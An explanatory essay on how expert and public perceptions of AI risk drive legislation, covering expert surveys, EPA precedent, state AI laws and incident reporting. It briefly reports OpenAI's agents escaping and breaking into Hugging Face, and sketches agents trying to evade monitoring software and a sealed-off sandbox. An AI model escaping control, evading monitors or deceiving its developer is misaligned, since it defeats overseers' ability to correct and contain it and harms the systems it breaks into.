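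Even people who work on the same machine can disagree widely about small probabilities. Price recounts that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure for the Space Shuttle, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. The shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. If p were that uncertain, the expected loss from B could be anything from $1 million to $1 billion a year.

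Price's rule is that worse disasters deserve attention at lower probabilities. One objection is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI. He answers that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and that people who manage risks often have to use rough and contested estimates because doing nothing is also a choice. He also considers "Pascal's mugging", the worry that if tiny probabilities count, anybody can block anything by describing a big enough disaster. He finds this worry reasonable but replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny.

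This is a good reason to investigate B. Spending $10 million to find out whether the expected loss is $1 million or $1 billion a year would be a bargain if the investigation could succeed. But it doesn't show that B should get more money than A, which depends partly on how much the money would achieve. Halving the fraud would save $100 million a year. Cutting p by a tenth of a percentage point would save the same amount, and that might turn out to be easy or impossible.

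Expected loss also leaves out things that many people care about. Losing $200 hurts a cleaner more than a surgeon. People who use a chatbot accept some risk in return for its help, whereas B could ruin people who have never used one. A government can compensate fraud victims and write better rules next year, but it cannot reverse an extinction. An economist could add some of these considerations to the formula, for example by counting poor people's losses double, but somebody would still have to choose the weights.

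### What 272 experts expected

Since nobody can measure p, governments usually ask experts to estimate it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 people recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

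Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24. For each one they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was within five years. These are the five risks they rated most severe if governments and companies carried on as usual, without additional safeguards for AI:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe within five years |
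|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. When they assumed that governments and companies would take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, ten times the annual chance at which B overtakes A.

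However, Saeri and colleagues defined "catastrophic" broadly. An outcome counted if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy or privacy. If a government values preventing one death at $10 million, a million deaths count as a loss of $10 trillion, which is 100 times the financial threshold. An expert who gave false information a 13% chance of catastrophe may have been thinking of a financial loss, and one who gave weapons 21% may have been thinking of a pandemic.

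Combining the 18 estimates would also be a mistake, because the risks overlap. For example, a single virus designed with AI could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Treating the risks as independent would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at over 85%, but Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results this way.

The choice of experts also affects the results. The team invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. People who study AI risk for a living and then volunteer for a survey about it are probably more worried than other AI experts, and each of them was rating their own speciality. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters,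 who are generalists with a strong record of prediction. But that record comes mostly from questions about the next few years, so it is limited evidence that superforecasters are right about something unprecedented.

The team describes its results as broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". But a tenfold reduction would turn a 10% chance over five years into 1%, or about 0.2% a year, which is the rate at which A and B tie.

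The experts did not share one ranking either. Each could pick any three of the 24 risks as top concerns, and only 26.8% picked the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks. Relying too much on AI ranked eighth among their concerns but twentieth for severity. So experts, like the public, can worry more about a risk they consider less severe.

### How the public's views compare

The experts' list overlaps considerably with American opinion. Experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks as a top concern, and of the dangers ABC News described in October 2026, AI hacking was the one that the most Americans considered a high risk. Job loss, which the public finds especially compelling, was not among the experts' five most severe risks. But inequality and unemployment were among the five that they thought would still carry a more than 10% chance of catastrophe even with precautions. Concentration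 of power is harder to compare because most of the polls asked about jobs, misuse and survival. The experts also finished their assessments before OpenAI's agents escaped, while the polls took place afterwards.

The comparison is fairer when both groups answer the same questions. In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, to rate the same statements as the German public. The results below show how likely and how personally risky each group rated some of the statements, from −100 to +100.

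| "In 10 years, AI…" | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 | 46 | 49 |
| is misused by criminals | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 67 | 13 | 62 | 38 |

Compared with the public, these experts thought AI was much less likely to destroy humanity or escape human control, and they rated crime and favouritism as both more likely and riskier. If these experts are the benchmark, the German public worried too much about catastrophe and too little about discrimination. The Delphi panel's estimates could support the opposite conclusion. Experts therefore don't provide a single benchmark, and politicians can choose a panel that supports the answer they want.

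The German results also rest on few expert answers, about 25 per statement, because each participant saw only some of the statements. Half of the experts had worked on AI for five years or less. Of all the experts, 78% were men, compared with 48% of the public sample, and surveys often find that men see less risk in technology than women do. Since 2024, AI researchers have also had good reason to reconsider what AI might do within ten years.

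Better forecasts would not settle the disagreement about jobs. Experts and the public gave fairly similar ratings to the likelihood and risk of AI destroying many jobs, but when Brauner and colleagues asked whether this would be good or bad overall, the experts averaged +3 and the public −34. One reason may be that AI researchers expect to do well out of automation. In their overall views of AI, experts gave benefits about three times as much weight as risks and the public about twice as much, a difference that doesn't mean either group is mistaken about the facts.

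### The EPA's unfinished business

Long before anyone compared lists of AI risks, the US Environmental Protection Agency compared its own priorities with those of its experts. In 1986 its head, Lee Thomas, asked about 75 of the agency's managers and specialists to rank 31 environmental problems by the risk they posed. The agency published the results in 1987 as *Unfinished Business*. In EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987), Frederick Allen, who had served on the task force, set its rankings beside opinion polls from 1984 to 1986. These are some of the differences:

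| Problem | Experts' ranking | Public's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste | Medium to low | High |
| Chemical accidents | Medium to low | High |
| Pesticides in food | High to medium | Medium |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low |
| Global warming | High for nature and welfare | Low |

The agency's priorities, and the laws behind them, were closer to public opinion than to the experts' rankings. If the experts were right, the agency was concentrating on the wrong problems.

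Allen thought the public ranked global warming low partly because few people knew much about it, and would probably rank it much higher if more did. As people learned more, their concern did grow and they abandoned the low ranking, which suggests that it was a mistake.

Hazardous waste is different. In the polls, 76% called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" environmental problem, but only 16% thought toxic waste was close enough to their homes to threaten their own health, so most of those who considered it serious did not think they were in danger. Allen suggests people minded because the risk was involuntary, groundwater could stay polluted for a very long time, and there was somebody to blame. The task force had deliberately left most such considerations out of its rankings, but Thomas said the agency needed to keep them in mind when it designed its programmes.

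The rankings were also limited to the risk that remained after existing controls. RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News, an environmental newsletter, pointed out in its summary of *Unfinished Business* that the agency's attention to some problems may be keeping their risk low. The same could happen with AI. If a company's filters stop nearly everyone who asks its chatbot for help with a pathogen, the remaining risk may look small, but that is no reason to remove the filters.

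In EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), the agency's outside scientific advisers reviewed the 1987 rankings and recommended that the agency direct its efforts to wherever it could reduce risk the most, and that its budget reflect this as far as the law allowed. They warned that spending limited money on lesser problems would leave society facing "needlessly high risks". They acknowledged that the rankings relied on incomplete data, and thought the rankings were valuable mainly because they got the agency to compare risks at all.

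### Mistakes or values?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks many differences between experts and the public are mistakes. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argues that when a danger arouses strong emotions, people focus on how bad it would be and think too little about how likely it is. He says a very cautious person might reasonably pay $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $900, but it would be a serious problem if they also paid $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of the same loss. The expected loss is 90 cents in the first case and less than one cent in the second.

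Sunstein argues that probability neglect leads people to demand laws against frightening but unlikely dangers, and that governments often oblige. He thinks people can also underreact, treating a real risk as though it were zero. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, his remedy for underreaction is to remind people of cases in which things did go wrong. In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, he proposed giving more authority over risk to experts whom politicians could not easily pressure.

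Paul Slovic, whose research did much to show that lay people consider more than deaths, joined the legal scholar Dan Kahan and others in opposing this proposal. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005) offers a different explanation, cultural cognition, which is the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit one's idea of a good society. People readily believe that AI is dangerous if they distrust big business, or that the danger is a hoax if they dislike regulation. *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (Kahan and Slovic, 2006) adds that experts' worldviews influence their judgements too, and that a democracy cannot simply dismiss the public's views as faulty reasoning.

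If *Fear of Democracy* is right, handing decisions to experts would replace the public's values with the experts' own. But the paper grants that Sunstein's plan has one attraction. Cost-benefit analysis hides the cultural conflict behind a decision, which may keep the law out of divisive fights over whose way of life it endorses.

In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) replied that cultural cognition is a result of bounded rationality, the limits on knowledge and attention that make people rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to believe what the people around you believe. Some of the gap between Democrats and Republicans over how serious AI's risks are may come from different values, but some probably comes from different beliefs about what AI can do, and those beliefs can be wrong.

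Sunstein is right that sharing a value does not make a factual belief true, but Kahan and Slovic rightly point out that experts have values too. The German academics' calmer view of job losses is a good example. The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since Sunstein concedes in a footnote that ordinary people sometimes rationally care about values that experts disregard.

In another footnote, more relevant to AI, Sunstein writes that where nobody can assign probabilities, people might do well to focus on the worst case. Under this maximin rule, they would choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary so widely that it comes close to being a risk to which nobody can assign a probability. So if a voter fears human extinction but cannot say how likely it is, that is not obviously the mistake Sunstein describes.

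Maximin can't be the whole answer, however, because it would put B ahead of A even if B's yearly chance were one in a trillion and its expected loss ten cents. Fear itself also does harm. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), Sunstein argues that a government should reduce even unjustified fear if the benefits exceed the costs. On that view, officials might be right to respond to public alarm about AI even when they think the danger is small, though reassurance could be cheaper than regulation.

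### When people know the facts

The remaining benchmark, considered public judgement, allows that the public may differ from experts because of mistakes or because of values. Someone who changes her ranking after learning the facts was mistaken by her own standards, while someone who understands the facts and keeps her ranking probably has different values from the experts. By this test, the public's low ranking of global warming in the 1980s looks like a mistake, and its high ranking of hazardous waste seems to reflect its values, at least in part.

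Testing whether an opinion survives new information and reflection has weaknesses. Whoever chooses the facts to present can influence the result, and people cannot work out the probability p by reflection alone. Organised deliberation can deal with the first problem better than the second. An opinion can also survive because people are stubborn, so it helps to check whether they are consistent. Researchers could ask two separate groups to divide a budget between harms A and B, telling one group that B has a 0.02% chance of happening each year and the other that it has a 2% chance. If both groups divided the money in the same way, they would be neglecting probability. If the second group gave much more to B but still spent generously on A, it would be considering probability along with something else, such as sympathy for people who are already losing money.

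Coleman and colleagues' research on extinction comes closest to such a test. In it, arguments did little to change how much priority people gave to preventing extinction. Participants thought prevention should be the highest priority only if the risk reached 30%, which is far too high a threshold if judged by expected deaths. It was not clearly an error by their own standards, because their reasons may have mixed factual beliefs that evidence could change, such as doubt that more money would reduce the risk, with values, such as a preference for helping people who are suffering now.

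## How legislators and regulators respond to public perception

Legislators usually respond to the opinions voters already hold, rather than those voters would form if they knew the facts and had time to reflect. They respond most on issues that decide votes. A senator who defies the public on inflation may lose her seat, but if she defies it on AI testing, hardly anyone will notice except the companies and campaigners who follow the bill.

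In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that companies usually get their way on subjects most voters ignore, such as the rules for corporate takeovers, because managers follow those rules closely and have lobbyists and expertise that legislators need. Congress became more dependent on such help in 1995, when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment, its own source of technical advice. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, lobbyists, companies and outside groups now supply that advice instead.

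Since few voters rank AI among their top issues, this theory predicts weaker rules than the public says it wants, and American policy fits the prediction. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) had 14,239 people in seven countries choose between pairs of hypothetical AI policies. Policies that put safety first won about 56% of the choices, compared with 44% for those that put innovation first. The American approach favours innovation and leaves much to the market. They judge it the least consistent of the major powers' approaches with what people wanted, Americans included.

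When voters pay little attention to an issue, organised groups benefit, and these need not be industry groups. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a provision that would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* notes that the vote matched public opinion, and that state attorneys general, state legislators and 17 Republican governors had opposed the provision. Senators are more likely to hear from their governor than from voters who rank AI low among their concerns.

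### Sudden events and fading attention

An incident can overcome the advantage of organised interests. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are sudden, uncommon events that do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn about at the same time. One example is the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in March 1989. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the 1970s, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the spill.

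Birkland also found that events influence policy more when an organised group is ready to use them. Earthquakes led to more discussion of prevention in Congress than hurricanes did, partly because earthquake scientists and engineers pushed for it. For AI, his theory predicts laws on harms that come from shocking incidents and few laws on harms that build up unnoticed, such as biased hiring. It also predicts that one loss-of-control incident would influence Congress more than any number of forecasts, provided somebody had a bill ready.

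In a 1972 essay on environmental politics, the economist Anthony Downs described an issue-attention cycle. Experts worry about a problem that the public ignores, until an event produces alarm and confidence that society can fix it. Many people then lose interest when they realise what a solution would cost. The issue enters a long period of neglect, but the agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually survive and keep doing some good.

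Downs thought an issue was likely to follow this course if it hurt only a minority, if its causes benefited many other people or a powerful few, and if it was not exciting enough to hold attention. Injuries from chatbots meet the first two conditions, since most users come to no harm and enjoy the product. Catastrophic risk fits less well because it threatens everybody and is dramatic enough to hold attention. The theory therefore predicts that legislators will have only a short time to act on chatbots, but it is less useful for predicting how long attention to catastrophic risk would last.

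The US AI Safety Institute is a small example of a government body surviving a drop in political interest. The United States set it up in 2023, when ChatGPT was new. The next administration was much less interested in safety, but it kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### What officials believe

Officials could also respond to AI because they share the public's perceptions, rather than because they fear voters. For *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected local officials in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later. ChatGPT was released about halfway between the two surveys. Over both years, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance by 2050, 69% expected more misinformation, and 56% thought it would make war between great powers more likely. About 64% wanted the government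 to regulate AI.

Support for regulation rose significantly between the two surveys, and most Republicans came to favour it, but officials' expectations of what AI would do did not change significantly. ChatGPT may have made AI seem more urgent to them without making it seem more dangerous. If so, demand for regulation can grow when an issue becomes more prominent, even if perceived risk stays the same.

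These officials resembled the public in other ways. Most (54%) did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face any in the next few years. They expected AI to change the country greatly but to bring few decisions for themselves, much as workers expect AI to take jobs but not theirs. In Britain, Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that only 23% of members of Parliament felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society.

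*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports an older survey of state legislators, from December 2021 and early 2022. In it, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait. Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators invited took part, and those who did were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues.

Policymakers now have much more experience with AI. Six in ten use it every day, including 69% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026). But using a chatbot to draft a memo teaches a legislator little about how a more powerful system might fail.

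Members of Congress also divide by party more sharply than their voters do. For NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members by their bills and public statements in mid-2026. Nearly 70% of the Republicans seemed generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats seemed generally critical. The two parties' voters were only seven points apart on Pew's question about concern. Mathur says the sorting was subjective, and it measured what members were willing to say. When she asked them to check their labels, so many Democratic offices objected to "critical" that she moved about a dozen members out of that group.

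Some officials fear an AI catastrophe. At a House roundtable in April 2026, members' worries ranged from federal workers pasting sensitive data into chatbots to the destruction of humanity (Office of Rep. Min, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026). *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports a survey of national security professionals, most of whom put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. Most also expected AI to roughly match human abilities within a few years, so they did not see the danger as distant. However, the survey covered only 111 people, few if any of them serving legislators, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI, supported it.

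On this evidence, officials share the public's general unease about AI, and in 2022 and 2023 they shared its inexperience. Nobody seems to have asked a large sample of legislators to rate AI's harms for dread or familiarity, so it is unclear whether they would rank those harms as the public does. However, Punchbowl's April survey of senior congressional aides showed that they know voters rank AI low.

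### What the states have passed

Most American AI law comes from the states. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counted 1,208 AI bills and 144 new laws that year, up from 634 bills and 99 laws in 2024. New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which defines "AI law" differently, counted 159 laws for 2025. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted another 109 by 1 July 2026, down slightly from 121 at the same point a year earlier. The drop might reflect the decline in attention that Downs describes, but it might also reflect President Trump's threat in December 2025 to sue states over their AI laws and withhold broadband money from them.

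Deepfakes were the most common subject by a wide margin. In an earlier count of the 2025 laws, MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) found that 65 of them, or 48%, dealt with deepfakes. Another 19 dealt only with governments' own use of AI. Deepfakes have identifiable victims, often teenage girls or politicians, and legislators have a personal interest in protecting politicians. Congress also passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The bill passed the House by 409 votes to 2 and became law in May 2025.

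The comparison between companion chatbots and frontier models, the most powerful AI systems, is more revealing because they started out level. In 2025 each was the subject of a small share of state bills, 3.8% for chatbots and 2.9% for frontier or foundation models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025). Each also produced two laws, one in California and one in New York. These are the results for the following year:

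| | Companion chatbots | Frontier model safety |
|---|---|---|
| State laws in 2025 | 2 | 2 |
| State laws passed by 1 July 2026 | 14 | 1 |
| Party in control of the states that passed them in 2026 | 8 Republican, 6 Democratic | 1 Democratic |

About one in eight of the AI laws that states enacted in the first half of 2026 concerned companion chatbots. Most of the chatbot laws require warnings that the chatbot is not human and precautions against self-harm and sexual content involving minors.

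Birkland's theory explains this difference well, since Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 and most legislatures next met in early 2026. A rival explanation is Trump's order of December 2025, which listed child safety among the subjects on which states could still legislate. That made a chatbot law a safer choice than a frontier law for a state that wanted to act on AI. New York had also passed its chatbot law before the Raines sued, although after the Florida mother sued Character.AI. Brennen thinks the subject would have attracted attention in any case, and the deaths and the order probably both mattered.

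Not every effort to address present harms succeeded. Brennen reports the "near total collapse" of broad laws against discrimination by algorithms. Colorado passed the most important one in 2024, but its legislators greatly reduced its scope in 2026, before it had protected anyone. Victims of such discrimination seldom know about it, so they can't testify. The record therefore suggests that legislators give priority to harms with visible victims, rather than to near-term harms in general.

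Partisanship was a problem for these laws, as well as invisibility. Jacobson and colleagues compared debates in three states and found that arguments about racial bias split legislators by party, while arguments about transparency did not. In 2019, Idaho legislators considered a bill on software that helps judges decide on bail. A representative of criminal defence lawyers dismissed bias in the software as "a theoretical potential problem". Legislators removed the requirement that the software be free of bias, kept a requirement to disclose how it worked, and passed the bill unanimously.

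### The laws on catastrophic risk

Several laws address catastrophic AI risk, so legislators do not act only on salient issues and visible victims. The table shows where these laws and the main federal proposals stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
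| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly audit by an outside body | Became law in 2026 |
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | Developers test models, reduce risks and report serious incidents | Applied from August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| House bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | National safety guidelines, with a three-year block on some state laws | Not passed |
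| Senate negotiators' draft | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, overriding state laws | Talks stalled in September; not passed |

California's SB 53 sets a modest threshold for "catastrophic" risk. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, so a single bad accident might count. The law's fullest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue (MultiState, 2025).

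No disaster prompted the state laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, when AI ranked low in every poll of priorities. Illinois legislators passed their bill before OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, although the incident may have made it easier for the governor to sign. The EU's duties for general-purpose models did follow an event, but it was the success of a product rather than the kind of event Birkland had in mind. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no special rules for these models, and lawmakers added them after people had seen what such systems, especially ChatGPT, could do.

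Expert advocacy is part of the explanation. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a working group of experts, whose report became the basis for SB 53. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the new bill was much narrower, and the state senate passed it 37–0. Jacobson and colleagues saw something similar in Colorado. A 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI had no academic witnesses and passed on a party-line vote. A 2022 bill on facial recognition, which six academics supported in hearings, won some Republican votes. The two bills differed in other ways, so the academics' support may not explain the difference in votes.

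Experts and campaigners can get legislators' attention without public pressure, but getting a law passed seems harder. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that warns of human extinction, has briefed members of Parliament directly. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored an amendment on AI emergencies, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Another MP introduced a bill that ControlAI drafted to prevent the development of superintelligence. But Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that bills of this type rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time.

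Industry acceptance only partly explains the passage of state AI laws. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, but The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes the law as the end of a years-long lobbying battle. According to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association was still complaining about inconsistent state rules on 1 December 2026. However, companies that dislike 50 different sets of rules may accept a single set they find tolerable. New York made this easier. Its legislature had passed a bill that would have barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that legislators bring it close to California's law. Carnegie Endowment (2026) presents the result as an alternative to a patchwork of state rules.

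The best-supported of the three explanations is that SB 53 required little of developers. The leading ones had already published safety frameworks, so the law mostly obliged them to keep publishing these and to follow them. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company that just meets the $500 million threshold. California's two bills had the same author and subject, but only the less demanding one became law. In the same autumn, Newsom also vetoed the LEAD for Kids Act, a strict bill on children's use of chatbots, even though children are about the most sympathetic victims a bill can have (Engine, *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, 2026). For Newsom, at least, how much a bill demanded seems to have mattered more than whether its victims were visible.

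Cost only partly explains which rules pass. Illinois requires burdensome yearly audits, and the EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $300 million for a company that takes in $10 billion. The EU added the duties behind these fines to a large product safety law that was already well advanced, so they did not have to win political attention by themselves.

These laws therefore fit the theory of quiet politics better than they first appear to. If business prevails when voters aren't watching, the theory predicts laws that business can tolerate rather than no laws at all, and a requirement that companies publish their own safety plans is fairly tolerable. Counting laws can obscure how lenient they are. Clahsen and colleagues distinguish between which risks a government chooses to regulate and how strictly it regulates them, and catastrophic AI risk has done better on the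 first measure than on the second.

### After the escape

The escape of OpenAI's agents is the nearest thing so far to a focusing event for loss of control, and it got legislators' attention. A committee of the British Parliament questioned the AI minister about it on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In the United States, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that members of both parties floated proposals amid concern that developers were losing control of their models. A draft Senate bill was far stronger than anything the states had passed. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) says it would have given the government power to stop a release.

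Two weeks later the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on 29 September that senators might not even be able to introduce a bill before the November election. Birkland's theory is mainly about what gets onto the agenda, so the delay doesn't yet count against it. Congress hadn't passed a law five months after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, either. But the agents' escape left nothing to film that was comparable to the dead seabirds shown on television for weeks after the oil spill.

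### Too late and too fast

When lawmaking depends on public attention, legislators may neglect a danger before an incident, even though specialists have already described it to them. After an incident, they may act so quickly that nobody checks whether the remedy's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

Congress neglected the risk of unsafe medicines until a disaster in 1937. Four years earlier, the Food and Drug Administration had asked it to replace a 1906 law that did not require companies to test medicines for safety, but manufacturers resisted and the bill stalled. In 1937 a chemist at the S. E. Massengill Company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a poison. The company checked the product's taste, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. Officials could seize the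 product only because its label called it an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. In June 1938 Congress passed a law requiring evidence of safety.

Germany responded hastily to the Fukushima nuclear accident. In autumn 2010 its parliament had extended the working lives of the country's reactors by 12 years on average. An earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Japanese plant on 11 March 2011. Within four days, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government ordered Germany's oldest reactors to shut down, before its own safety commission had reviewed them. In June parliament voted to close all the others by the end of 2022. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that fossil fuels replaced much of the lost power, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

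Some would dispute that Germany overreacted when it decided to phase out nuclear power after the Fukushima accident. Many Germans had opposed nuclear power for decades, and the decision largely restored a phase-out that an earlier government had agreed to. The accident had also shown that a rich, careful country could lose control of a reactor. But the plants in Bavaria were not at risk from a tsunami, and the government did not weigh the deaths from coal before it acted.

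American drug regulators had an advantage over Merkel's government because a bill was already available when the elixir killed people. Congress had argued over the bill for four years, and legislators mainly needed to add the requirement for safety evidence.

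## Oversight that does not depend on public attention

Having a bill ready shortens the wait for legislation after a disaster, but it doesn't help the people killed in the disaster. Some institutions can act before a disaster and keep working after voters lose interest, because they have permanent staff whose job is to look for problems. These institutions matter most where victims can't see the harm or only the developer can measure the danger.

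### Harms that nobody sees

An applicant can't complain about a hiring program if she doesn't know it rejected her. New York City tried to fix this through disclosure. Since July 2023, employers there who use certain automated hiring tools have had to tell applicants, commission a yearly independent audit for bias and publish a summary of it. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The others may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement and lets employers decide whether theirs do.

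New York City mostly waited for complaints, and it received two in two years, according to a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. Disclosure evidently does little unless inspectors look for harm. Inspectors could send employers matched applications that differ in a single detail, which would take staff time but would not require a complaint. The main objection to audits of hiring software is that they can certify an unfair program as fair. New York's audits compare results by sex and by race or ethnicity, so they would not help an applicant whom the software marked down for her age.

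Other harms go unseen because luck or a safeguard prevented them. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System still works in much the same way. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong. At least two analysts read the report and alert the FAA if the hazard is urgent. They may telephone the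 reporter for details before they remove the names, return the slip that identifies the reporter, and add the account to a public database. A pilot can use the slip to prove that he reported an unintentional violation within ten days, in which case the FAA waives the penalty. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or pilots with a recent violation on their record.

In the late 1990s the system handled about 30,000 reports a year for roughly $2 million, or less than $70 per report. Its effect on safety is hard to measure. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but after the TWA crash the FAA also made airlines install devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports can't show how common a mistake is.

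A similar scheme for AI would collect events such as an agent's failed attempt to get around its restrictions. Suppose a company runs its agents 100,000 times and they make 200 such attempts. Monitoring software stops 190, and the last barrier, a sealed-off computer, stops the other ten. A record of accidents would include none of these attempts, but a record of near misses would show that the software missed one in twenty, leaving only the last barrier to stop them.

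AI could fairly easily have a neutral recipient for reports. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could receive them, as NASA does in aviation, since it has no power to punish anyone. Immunity would help less, because an AI engineer has more to fear from her employer than from a regulator. California's SB 53 protects only those whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. Competition is another obstacle. A developer's report of a near miss might reveal how it trains its models, whereas an airline loses nothing when a rival learns about a confusing runway approach.

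The reporting duties now in force mostly concern harm that has already happened. Under SB 53, developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: an injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, an injury from loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Only the fourth can be a near miss. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Last summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody is known to have been injured,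 so only the fourth category could have applied, and whether it did is debatable.

The EU's duty is broader. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours. All these duties fall on the makers of the most powerful models, so the reports will cover little about hiring software. From July 2027, California will also require operators of companion chatbots to report how often they refer users to crisis services.

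One objection to every scheme of this kind is that a company that watches its agents closely will find and report more incidents than a careless one, and may look worse as a result. If regulators or journalists rank companies by these counts, companies will learn to monitor their agents less closely.

### When attention fades

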